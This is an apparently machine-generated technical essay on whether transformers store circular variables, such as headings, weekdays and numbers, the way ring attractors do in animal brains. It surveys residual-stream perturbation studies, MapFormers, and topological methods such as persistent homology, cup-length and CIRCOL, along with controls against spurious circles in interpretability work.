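A transformer's layers are the weakest match to an attractor. An attractor describes what happens when the same rule applies repeatedly, but each of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers has its own weights. *Nonequilibrium Phases of Repulsive Self-Attention* (2026) makes this point about Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small disturbances grow or shrink when one rule repeats endlessly. These exponents suit a network that reuses its layers, but in an ordinary transformer, researchers can only measure how much a disturbance has grown after a limited number of layers.

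A transformer can keep an angle from layer to layer without an attractor. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so an angle stored there persists unless a later layer changes it. A disturbance persists in the same way, whereas a ring attractor would remove any part of it that lay off the ring.

Attention can read the vectors at earlier token positions directly. These vectors don't fade or drift as the text grows, so a model doesn't have to maintain an activity bump from one token to the next.

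Text generation is a loop because each new token becomes input for the next pass through the same weights. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) treats one pass as the rule that the loop repeats, and describes correct and false answers as two basins of attraction. Changing the activity in layer 20 at a single step made 58% to 67% of correct answers false but corrected at most 29% of false ones. This asymmetry is consistent with an attractor, but a wrong word already in the text could also lead the model to continue with a false answer. Even if the two basins exist, they can store a choice between two answers but cannot store an angle.

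Some transformers reuse their layers, such as the language model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), which passes its activity through one block of layers many times. This activity settled at a fixed point for many tokens and traced an orbit for others. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows an example in which activity in the layers inside the block also traced orbits. These orbits are not evidence of a stored angle, because activity on an orbit keeps moving, whereas activity in a ring attractor can rest at any point.

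### One sequence of turns in two systems

Suppose that an agent starts facing north, follows the commands right, right, left, around and right, and then has to report its heading.

In a compass circuit, the bump of activity starts at north. Shift neurons push it around the ring during each turn, and it stays in place when the turn ends. The next turn starts from there, so the circuit needs no record of earlier turns, but it also has no way to check them. If the turns add up to a full circle and the circuit registers only 95% of each one, the bump ends 18 degrees short of north and stays wrong until a landmark corrects it.

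*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that a tiny transformer can follow such commands without holding a heading. Right counts as 1 quarter turn clockwise, around as 2 and left as 3, and T is the largest number of commands the network must handle.

1. At each position, attention gives every command so far the same weight, 1/T. A padding token absorbs the rest of the attention.
2. The output of attention is therefore the sum of the commands' numbers divided by T.
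3. The feedforward network converts this output into the remainder after dividing the sum by 4, which gives the heading.

The table follows both systems, with T = 10 for the transformer.

| Command | True heading | Compass registering 95% of each turn | Sum of commands | Output of attention | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | East, 90° | 85.5° | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Right | South, 180° | 171° | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
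| Left | East, 90° | 85.5° | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Around | West, 270° | 256.5° | 7 | 0.7 | 3 |
| Right | North, 0° | 342° | 8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The transformer calculates all five headings at once, each from the original commands. A mistake in the heading after the third command therefore does not affect the later headings, although misreading that command would affect all of them.

This method becomes harder as sequences get longer, because the outputs for neighbouring sums differ by only 1/T. *Rational Transductors* (2026) trained networks to count the ones in a string of digits modulo 5. A standard transformer succeeded only partly on strings of 50 digits, the training length, and fell to chance on longer ones. A network with an added recurrent state that could rotate but not grow or shrink learned the task. For long sequences, carrying a cyclic state forward can therefore work better than adding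 everything up again.

Trained transformers use other shortcuts. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studied models that followed a series of rearrangements of objects. Some combined neighbouring steps, then combined the results in later layers, so five steps would take three rounds of combining. Others first worked out whether the total rearrangement was odd or even, then calculated the rest separately.

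Pretrained language models may not hold, update or restore an angle at all. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B sequences of two to ten turns and asked for the final direction without written reasoning. The Qwen models got 23% to 28% right, close to chance for four directions. Linear probes could barely decode the heading from any layer of either family, although they could partly decode positions in a related task. Llama scored 4% or less on every task, including those where probes could decode the position, so it may have had trouble with the answer format. These are small models from 2024, and larger ones may do better.

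An and colleagues suggest that written reasoning would help by putting intermediate states into the text. A model could write the new direction after each command, so that the next step involves only one turn. Writing the direction also rounds the angle. If the activity is 10 degrees away from east but the model still writes "east", the error disappears. This resembles a network with four separate stable states more than a ring attractor. If the model wrote the wrong direction, however, that error would remain in the text.

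The Manhattan taxi model combines both approaches, since it calculates its position from several recent estimates. Beckmann and colleagues found that the wrong intersection was sometimes the most active. In most of these errors, the two intersections had similar representations and allowed the same moves, so the next move was still legal. The model could then recover by using its earlier, correct estimates. A ring attractor has no such record, so it needs outside information to return the bump to the correct angle.

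Models differ in how much they depend on attending to earlier tokens. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) erased the activity at earlier direction tokens in GPT-2 models trained on grids. One model no longer needed those tokens after the middle layers, but others still did.

### The attractor tests applied to transformer circles

The table applies the tests used for head-direction cells to four circular codes in transformers.

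| Test | Modular addition, one-layer network | Numbers in language models | Weekdays in language models | Goal compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The states occupy few dimensions | Met | Met | Met | Untested |
| Activity returns to the nearest point of the loop | Not applicable | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| No position on the loop is preferred | Not applicable | Untested | Not met | Untested |
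| The same states appear in different conditions | Not applicable | Met | Met | Untested |
| Equal changes in the variable cover equal distances | Met | Met | Untested | Untested |
| A second input moves the angle along the loop | Met | Met | Not met | Untested |
| The state lasts after its input has gone | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

A one-layer network performs only one task and has no later layers in which activity could return to the loop. The number circles do better on the remaining tests. Llama uses them for months and hours as well as plain sums, and in GPT-J a helix with evenly spaced angles reproduces most of their effect.

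The weekday circle fails two tests. Steering along it in an early layer changed Llama's output in steps, which suggests seven preferred positions, and Llama adds days with its number code instead of the circle. The circle passes the test of different conditions because its seven clusters keep their arrangement across many kinds of text. No experiment has matched the test of sleep, since removing the word "Monday" also removes what the model is representing.

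The goal compass looks most like a heading, but its two dimensions come from how the researchers constructed its axes. They also reset the angle before every move, so the experiment couldn't show whether a new angle would last. The taxi followed the chosen direction best near Manhattan's long axis, which might reflect either preferred angles or the layout of the streets.

The last test does not apply to transformers because they can read their input again at every layer and every pass. They do not have to maintain an angle on their own, unlike a fly's brain, which must maintain its heading in the dark.

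### Disturbing the residual stream

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) looked for attractor-like behaviour across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded activity at the last token of 1,000 text samples, at two points in each layer, which gave 64 steps. The activity followed a consistent curved path when plotted along its two main directions of variation. They then ran the model on a single sentence, moved its activity to points on a grid in this plane, and tracked it for the next 12 steps.

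After changes in layers 7, 15 and 23, the activity tended to return towards its undisturbed path. After changes in layer 0, it often ended far from that path, and changes in layer 31 had even more drastic effects. Fernando and Guitchounts describe the self-correction as strongest in the lower layers, but in their comparison the activity recovered most reliably after changes in the middle of the network. The failure at layer 31 is unsurprising, because hardly any processing remains after it.

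The changes were also unnatural because each replacement kept only the two chosen coordinates and set everything else to its average, which removed most of the information about the sentence. Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that a model might respond differently to subtler changes.

Even a full return to the undisturbed path would be weak evidence for a ring attractor. Suppose activity starts on a ring at an angle of 0 degrees and a distance of 1 from the centre, and a disturbance moves it to 60 degrees and a distance of 1.5.

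| Response of later processing | Final angle | Final distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the nearest point of the ring | 60° | 1 |
| Return to the undisturbed run | 0° | 1 |
| Return to the average over all angles | None | 0 |
| No correction | 60° | 1.5 |

After a disturbance, a memory for angles must remove the distortion while keeping the new angle. Only a return to the nearest point on the ring does both. A return to the path of the undisturbed run erases the new angle, and it could happen simply because later layers read the unchanged text again. Fernando and Guitchounts measured distance from the undisturbed path in a plane that did not represent any known angle, so their experiment could not detect a ring attractor.

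Some measures of recovery can improve when no correction has happened. If two runs have the activity (1, 0) and (0, 1), their cosine similarity is 0. If later layers add (3, 3) to both, they become (4, 3) and (3, 4), with a similarity of 0.96, but the difference between them is unchanged. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that similarity to the undisturbed run rose after researchers injected a vector. It also found that the injected component shrank exponentially over the layers, which is better evidence of correction.

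*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports especially strong recovery in a small part of the residual stream closely tied to the model's prediction. Researchers turned this part almost completely away from its original direction in an early layer. By the second-to-last layer, it was back within 0.2 to 1.7 degrees of that direction in seven models. Recovery was weaker in three others, and in one of these the error reached about 30 degrees on a more varied set of prompts. Here too, the activity returned to what it had been in the undisturbed run.

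The corrections may keep activity inside separate regions instead of on a continuous curve. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions in which small changes hardly affect the output. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper with training and in larger models. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that this robustness is stronger when more layers separate the change from the measurement.

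However, these regions need not be attractors in the strict sense. *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (2026) searched four small models for directions in which the flow from layer to layer nearly stops. Of 111 candidates, 9 were attractors and 91 were saddles, which draw activity in along some directions and push it away along others.

### A transformer built for path integration

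Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *MapFormers*, built transformers that track position by adding up rotations. In ordinary rotary encoding, the total rotation only counts tokens. In a MapFormer, each token's angle depends on what the token is:

1. A learned matrix reduces the token's vector to one or two numbers that describe a movement. Tokens that do not move the agent should produce zero.
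2. Another learned matrix turns these numbers into an amount Δₜ for each pair of coordinates. Multiplying it by a learned rate ω gives the angle θₜ = ωΔₜ.
3. The model adds up the angles of all the tokens so far.
4. It rotates its position code, or its query and key vectors, by the total.

Rotations in a plane combine by adding their angles, so the model can calculate the totals for all positions in parallel, whereas earlier recurrent models of this kind had to multiply one matrix after another. For the five commands above, the angles 90, 90, −90, 180 and 90 degrees give totals of 90, 180, 90, 270 and 360 degrees. When attention compares the first and third positions, the difference between their totals is zero, so the encoding gives them the same heading even though they are two tokens apart.

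In one test, a MapFormer received a sequence of moves on a grid alternating with the objects found there, with no labels to show which tokens were moves. The objects were placed at random, so the model could predict an object reliably only by detecting that the moves had led back to a location it had already visited. Rambaud and colleagues report that MapFormers generalized almost perfectly to cases harder than those in training, while standard models failed on them.

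A MapFormer needs no attractor to stay on its circles, because a rotation never changes a vector's length. But as in a compass circuit, an error in one movement remains in every later total. The parallel method works only when the order of movements makes no difference, so for cases such as rotations in three dimensions, where order matters, a MapFormer has to multiply its matrices in sequence. Since the researchers built the rotations in, these circles are not evidence about what ordinary transformers learn.

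### Other ways a brain could hold a heading

The idea that brains use ring attractors also rests partly on inference. Recordings show a bump of neural activity that persists and drifts, but more than one mechanism could produce this over the seconds or minutes of an experiment.

The brain's ring may be only approximately an attractor. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* reports simulations in which small random changes to the connections of a six-neuron ring left between 2 and 12 isolated resting points. The ring itself survived, and activity still returned to it quickly but then drifted slowly along it. A theorem guarantees that the ring survives, with only slow drift along it, after any sufficiently small change to an attractor of this type. If the drift never exceeds 0.01 radians per second, the error after 10 seconds is at most 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. Seelig and Jayaraman found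 a scatter of about 44 degrees after pauses in the dark, which could easily hide such a drift.

A circuit could also store a heading in the timing of oscillations. In *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023) propose a circuit for the fly with two oscillators of equal period. Clockwise turns advance one oscillator, anticlockwise turns advance the other, and the difference between their phases gives the heading. If the period is 100 milliseconds, a clockwise turn of 90 degrees advances the first oscillator by 25 milliseconds. An anticlockwise turn of 36 degrees then advances the second by 10 milliseconds, leaving a difference of 15 milliseconds, or 54 degrees.

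In this model, signals from the two oscillators travel along delay lines and arrive together at a place that depends on their phase difference. Neurons there respond most, creating a bump of activity. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with every cycle, but calcium imaging is slow enough to average this out. Park and colleagues conclude that at this time scale the bump would be indistinguishable from a ring attractor's.

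The oscillators do not need finely tuned connections around the ring, but their periods have to match. With periods of 100 and 101 milliseconds, the heading would drift by about 36 degrees per second. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that fixed delays in the nerve fibres could keep the periods equal. Even without an exact ring attractor, the heading would still depend on ongoing recurrent activity, whereas a transformer stores its vectors.

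Experiments could distinguish an oscillator memory from a ring attractor. If a phase difference between oscillators stores the heading, resetting the oscillators should erase it at once, and destroying many of the neurons that show the bump should leave it intact. In a ring attractor, those neurons hold the heading, so destroying them should disrupt it. Evidence from the fly already counts against the simplest oscillator model. Kim and colleagues used light to create artificial bumps in the compass neurons, and the new bumps persisted after the light went off. If those neurons only displayed a phase difference held elsewhere, the original bump should have returned.

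## What neuroscience methods can offer interpretability

Chaudhuri and colleagues found the ring in neural activity from the mouse thalamus before they compared it with head direction. People who study language models often start with known labels instead, such as days or months, then average the activity for each and look for a plane in which the averages form a circle. Methods from neuroscience could make such findings more reliable, but the methods would need adapting, because a language model represents thousands of things at once and many cyclic variables have only a few values.

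### Finding a loop in a cloud of points

Persistent homology builds a network by growing a ball around each data point and linking two points when their balls touch. Balls of diameter ε touch when their centres are within ε of each other. The method fills in a triangle when all three corners are within ε of one another.

The points on a noisy circle are separate at first, then link into short chains as ε grows. The loop is born at the value of ε where the chains close into a ring. More links thicken the ring as ε increases further, and the loop dies when a triangle is large enough to cover the hole. Noise also creates small loops, but they usually die soon after birth.

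Suppose 12 points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. Neighbours are 0.52 apart, so the loop appears at ε = 0.52. Points four steps apart are 1.73 apart, so at ε = 1.73 three such points form a triangle around the centre and the loop disappears. If noise moves each point by up to 0.05, the distances between points change by at most 0.1, and so do the loop's birth and death. The loop therefore still lasts over a range of ε of at least 1.0.

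Researchers need a rule for deciding which loops last long enough to count. In *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System*, Kang, Xu and Morozov sorted the loops by lifetime and counted those above the largest gap. This rule would give one loop for lifetimes of 1.2, 0.2 and 0.15, but also for lifetimes of 0.2, 0.12 and 0.1, even if all three of the latter came from noise.

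A null distribution shows what lifetimes to expect by chance. For a neural recording, researchers can make one like this:

1. Shift each neuron's recording in time by a different random amount, moving the end round to the start. Each neuron keeps its own pattern of firing, but its relations to the other neurons disappear.
2. Find the longest-lived loop in the shifted data.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and compare the results with the real loop.

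If the real loop outlasts all 1,000, the chance of a loop this long under the null is about 1 in 1,000 or less.

Separate prompts to a language model have no shared time axis, so the equivalent is to shuffle each coordinate's values across prompts. This null is too weak, because shuffling also removes correlations unrelated to loops. A stricter comparison uses random points from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariances as the real data.

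### Turning a loop into an angle

Persistent cohomology, which Gardner and colleagues used on grid cells, finds the same loops as persistent homology but also gives each point a circular coordinate, which is its position on the loop.

In a ring of six points, each linked to its two neighbours, suppose one link has the value 1 and the others have 0, so that the values add up to 1 around the ring. Minimizing the sum of the squared values while keeping their total at 1 gives each link 1/6 and reduces the sum of squares from 1 to 1/6. Treating each value as a fraction of a full turn and adding them up from any starting point gives the six points the angles 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. In real data, the values must also add up to zero around every filled triangle, so that a point's angle does not depend on the path taken to it.

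The resulting angle has no name. A loop in neural activity might follow the direction of the head, the direction of movement or something nobody measured. Grande and Meilă (2026), in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, introduced a method called CIRCOL in July 2026 to choose between such explanations. The researcher supplies a list of candidate variables, and CIRCOL calculates two numbers for each:

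- The winding number is how many times the candidate goes round during one trip around the loop.
- The energy is the sum of the squared changes in the candidate along the links, weighted to correct for uneven sampling.

The table shows both numbers for four candidates on the ring of six, with all links weighted equally.

| Candidate | Change along each link, in turns | Winding number | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
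| The angle itself | 1/6 each time | 1 | 0.17 |
| Twice the angle | 1/3 each time | 2 | 0.67 |
| An uneven trip round | 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 1 | 0.22 |
| A change that reverses | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | 0 | 0.06 |

The last candidate has the lowest energy but does not go round the loop, so it cannot explain the loop. CIRCOL picks the lowest-energy candidate among the others, which is the angle itself. If the data contain several loops, it goes through the candidates in order of increasing energy and keeps each one that adds something new, until it has accounted for every loop.

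Grande and Meilă tested CIRCOL on head-direction cells from the mouse postsubiculum, using data from Duszkiewicz and colleagues. When the list included the measured head direction, its winding number was close to 1, as expected. In a harder test, they left out the measured head direction, chose seven cells whose preferred directions covered the circle, and treated the cells' order as unknown. Seven cells can be arranged around a circle in 360 orders if the starting point and the direction around it don't matter. Grande and Meilă built a candidate angle from each order, and CIRCOL picked the angle built from the correct order.

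This is good evidence that the method works when a strong loop is present, but it comes from one recording of favourably chosen cells. CIRCOL can only select from the list it receives. It also relies on persistent cohomology, which is slow for large point clouds and can miss a loop if a few outliers lie across the hole.

Calendar dates would suit Grande and Meilă's method, although they did not test it on language models. For the loop of 365 dates, the candidates could include the time of year, the day of the month and the day of the week. The day of the month cycles 12 times a year, so it would have a winding number of 12 and about 144 times the energy of the time of year.

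### Telling a torus from other shapes

Counting loops and cavities cannot always identify a shape. The grid-cell torus and a hollow sphere with two circles attached at a point both have one connected piece, two loops and one cavity. *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?* (Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou, 2025) uses a measure called cup-length to distinguish them.

Cutting each loop shows the difference between a torus and the sphere with two circles. A cut across one loop of the torus runs along the other loop, so the two cuts cross. On the sphere with two circles, each cut is a single point on its own circle, and the cuts never meet. The cup product is an algebraic version of this test that combines two loops and checks whether the result is a cavity. The torus has a cup-length of 2, and the other shape has a cup-length of 1.

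Ivshina and colleagues applied the test to 27 recordings of grid cells from the experiments by Gardner and colleagues, covering several modules in different environments and stages of sleep. Counting holes had suggested a torus in 24 of the recordings, and cup-length confirmed it in 17. In two recordings from awake rats, the hole counts matched a torus, but the cavity appeared only after the longest-lived loop had disappeared, so the features could not belong to one torus at any single scale.

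Failing to detect a torus is weak evidence that none exists. Ivshina and colleagues ran their test on only some of the data points, called landmarks, to keep the calculation manageable. On an artificial torus with heavy noise, the test found the torus in none of five trials with 150 landmarks, but in four of five with 250.

Cup-length could help show whether a language model combines two cycles. Activity for phrases such as "3 pm on Tuesday" would form a torus if the hour and the weekday each had their own circle. Gupta and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B on sentences with a clock time followed by a weekday. They found that, at the weekday's token, the representation of the time varied mostly along a single direction, at 88 degrees to the plane of the weekday ring. That suggests a cylinder, which has one loop and no cavity. Activity at the hour's token might have a different shape.

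### Three experiments to borrow

The first method is to recover a variable without using its labels, as Chaudhuri and colleagues did for head direction. An experimenter could record a language model's activations for all 365 dates in many sentences. Without using the order of the dates, the experimenter would isolate the relevant directions and fit a closed curve to the result. The experimenter would then compare position on the curve with the calendar, adjusting only the starting point and the direction of travel.

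A second experiment would test whether the ring still appears when the context changes. The closest match to recording in darkness or sleep would be to refer to a day without naming it, as "two days after Monday" does for Wednesday. If the activity then lay at Wednesday's place on the original ring, the ring would not just be a property of the seven day names. The model might compute the day at a later token, so the experimenter would have to search several token positions and correct for the greater chance of a false match.

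The third method is to disturb the activity and measure how it returns, both along the curve and away from it. Gupta and colleagues did part of this when they measured how tiny changes to Llama's weekday activity affected later layers. The low sensitivity they found at each day extended beyond the ring, along that day's spoke. In Llama and Mistral, the pattern appeared whether the changes pointed along the ring, towards its centre or out of its plane. The difference in sensitivity between the days and the gaps grew from layer to layer. It shrank but did not disappear when they excluded the scores of weekday words from the output measurement.

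Low sensitivity shows that a disturbance has little effect, but not where the activity goes afterwards. An experimenter could test this by taking a sentence about 1 March, moving its activity to the position for 20 March and also pushing it off the curve. The behaviour would resemble a ring attractor's only if the activity returned to the curve at 20 March. The experimenter would also need to block attention to the original date so that later layers could not retrieve that date again.

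### Too many features and too few points

Neuroscientists found their clearest rings and tori in populations of neurons that mainly encode one variable. A transformer's residual stream holds thousands of features in superposition, and the other features can hide a circular one.

Kang and colleagues simulated a mild version of this problem. They reliably found the torus formed by grid cells when they added fewer than two unrelated cells per grid cell. When they combined grid cells with head-direction cells, they found all three cycles (two for position and one for direction) only if neither group greatly outnumbered the other. Otherwise, they found only the larger group's shape.

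Mixing signals within each unit did much less harm. When Kang and colleagues replaced single grid cells with random combinations of many, they found the torus about as often as before, because random mixing roughly preserves the distances between patterns. So in a residual stream, irrelevant features cause trouble by adding to the distances between patterns, but the mixing of many features in each coordinate isn't a serious problem.

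Suppose a variable traces a circle of radius 1, and other features vary independently along 1,000 further dimensions with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each. These features add about 2 × 1,000 × 0.1² = 20 to the squared distance between any two prompts. With many points on the circle, persistent homology would normally detect the loop at distance thresholds from nearly 0 to 1.73. The added features shift this range to about √20 = 4.47 to √23 = 4.80, which shortens the loop's lifetime by four-fifths, and random variation blurs each distance by about 0.1.

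Researchers therefore have to find the right subspace first. Sparse autoencoders can suggest one by grouping related features. Averaging over many sentences removes much of the unrelated variation, and comparing copies of a sentence that differ in one word removes the effect of their shared context.

The number of distinct values is harder to increase. A 1,000-second recording divided into 0.2-second intervals gives 5,000 moments at which an animal may face any direction. The week has seven days, and more sentences about Tuesday only add points to the same cluster.

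In persistent homology, seven points spaced evenly on a flat circle of radius 1 are enough to produce a long-lived loop, which appears at a distance threshold of 0.87 and disappears at 1.95. These values are the same whether the points are samples from a continuous circle or seven separate states, so the method cannot determine which of the two a model uses for weekdays. The loop's birth is more informative than its lifetime, because a late birth reveals large gaps between points. In Llama, Gupta and colleagues found that adjacent weekdays were about 0.90 ring radii apart.

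With only seven weekdays, the method can also miss a real order. Suppose each day's vector has length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.3 to its neighbours, and a similarity of 0 to every other day. Neighbouring days are then 1.18 apart and all other pairs are 1.41 apart, so the loop lasts only from a distance of 1.18 to 1.41. Dates, times, colours and compass bearings would be better subjects than weekdays because they have many more values.

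### Circles that come from the analysis

Many pictures of circles in language models depend on principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Shinn (2023) described how this method can produce waves, called phantom oscillations, from data that contain no oscillation. In a commentary on that work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) warned that such methods optimize particular statistical features, which don't always match the most intuitive explanation.

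Smoothness is enough to cause the problem. If neighbouring points are similar and the similarity fades with distance, the principal components are waves, for much the same reason that the eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are. A random walk in a very large number of dimensions is an extreme example. Its first component is half a cosine cycle and explains 61% of the variance, its second is a full cycle and explains 15%, and its third is one and a half cycles and explains 7%. Plotting the first two components against each other produces an arch, even though the walk never repeats.

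Processing the data can turn the arch into a circle. Suppose a researcher assigns pure noise to the 365 dates and then smooths it by averaging each date with its neighbours, treating 31 December and 1 January as adjacent. The strongest waves then complete one full cycle over the year, and the first two components form a circle in calendar order.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues had to rule out phantom oscillations when they found a helix in networks that predict the properties of atomic nuclei. The typical signs, which they describe in *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), are that each component has its own frequency and that lower frequencies explain more variance. They first kept only the leading components and found that the networks still predicted well. This shows that the components contain useful information, but not that the waves matter, since the leading components of any smooth curve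 preserve most of its shape. More convincingly, they found that the components also separated odd from even proton numbers, which smoothness alone would not produce. They then changed the shape of a fitted helix and found that its length and radius affected the predictions differently.

A linear probe can create a circle. Seven vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always linearly independent, so a linear map can send them to any seven points in a plane. A probe trained to give each weekday the cosine and sine of its angle can therefore produce a perfect ring from seven random vectors. Using more sentences for each day does not prevent this if that day's vectors stay close together.

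Training a probe on six days of the week and testing it on the seventh can help show whether the model represents the days in a circle. If the days lie on a flat circle, the probe will put the seventh in the right place. If their vectors are random, it will put the seventh near the centre. If the days form a bent loop, the result would be somewhere in between, so a poor result does not rule out a circular order.

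A plane chosen without using the labels is safer, but only if the researcher did not search through many planes. Seven random points, one for each day of the week, fall into calendar order with a probability of 1 in 360. Across 50 independent planes, the chance that at least one shows the right order is 13%. Twelve months are much less likely to fall into order by chance, with a probability of about 1 in 20 million for each plane.

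The table lists controls for these errors and for circles that a model does not use.

| Possible error | Control |
|---|---|
| The probe creates the circle | Leave out some values and predict their places; repeat the fit with the labels in random order |
| Smooth data create the waves | Analyse random data with the same smoothness; check that the two ends meet |
| The search finds a circle by chance | Repeat the whole search on shuffled data |
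| Separate clusters look like a continuous ring | Report the gaps; look for natural inputs that fall inside them |
| The circle is real but the model does not use it | Change the angle and compare the effect with that of an equally large change elsewhere |

The last control matters because even a strong periodic signal may be unusable, as the spikes in number embeddings showed.

### What topology has found in language models

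The most specific topological results for transformers come from small networks trained on modular addition, where researchers used persistent homology to distinguish discs, circles and tori. In language models, researchers have mainly used persistent homology to summarize large sets of activations rather than to identify a particular variable.

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four pretrained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, training them further to be helpful, harmless or both. At each stage, they recorded the final token's activity for 750 prompts and measured how much the births and deaths of loops had changed.

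Most of the change came early in training. To check that the timing mattered, the researchers shuffled the saved training stages and repeated the calculation. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and goal, the real order had more early change than expected from the shuffled orders. The change could also occur without an obvious difference in behaviour. In three of the models, the share of harmful requests refused stayed near 2% to 3%.

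Simpler measurements, such as the movement of the cloud's centre, also detected the early burst. These measurements soon returned to their usual level while the loops kept changing, so topology did add some information. But Malhotra and colleagues did not link any loop to a variable. When they compared the clouds with random Gaussian ones, single topological measures were not informative, and the useful signal was in the combined changes across many measures. Their results therefore characterise training more than they demonstrate a ring.

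Other methods use different point clouds. *TIPS* (2026) uses the tokens of a single question as the points, and *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) uses the attention patterns of the heads in a model's last 15 layers. A loop in either cloud could have many causes, so explaining it would require a list of candidate causes, as in CIRCOL, and then an intervention.

### Advantages of studying a model

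Neuroscientists can often describe only the shape of neural activity. Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023), in *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, point out that this shape, or manifold, does not determine the circuit that produces it. For example, a ring of head-direction activity could come from excitation between cells with similar preferred directions, or from structured inhibition between head-direction cells and cells that respond to turning. To tell such circuits apart, researchers need to measure the connections or disturb them experimentally.

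In an open language model, researchers can record every activation and read every weight. They can also rerun the model on the same input with only one thing changed, as Gupta and colleagues did when they swapped the weekdays in excerpts from ordinary text. The equivalent in a mouse would be to return its whole brain to the same state seven times, with its head pointing in a different direction each time.

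Interventions are also easier in models than in brains. Moving the bump of activity in a fly's brain takes genetic modification, a laser and a microscope, while a few lines of code can move a model's activity to hundreds of places on and around a ring. This makes it practical to test a circle's function soon after finding it, and to run the same test on many control directions.

Researchers still need to design experiments carefully when they have complete access to a model. Weights can be readable but hard to understand, and an intervention can easily put the model into a state that no text would produce. Researchers can reduce the risk of such states by comparing each altered activation with those from real text, and by checking that small changes have the same kind of effect as large ones.
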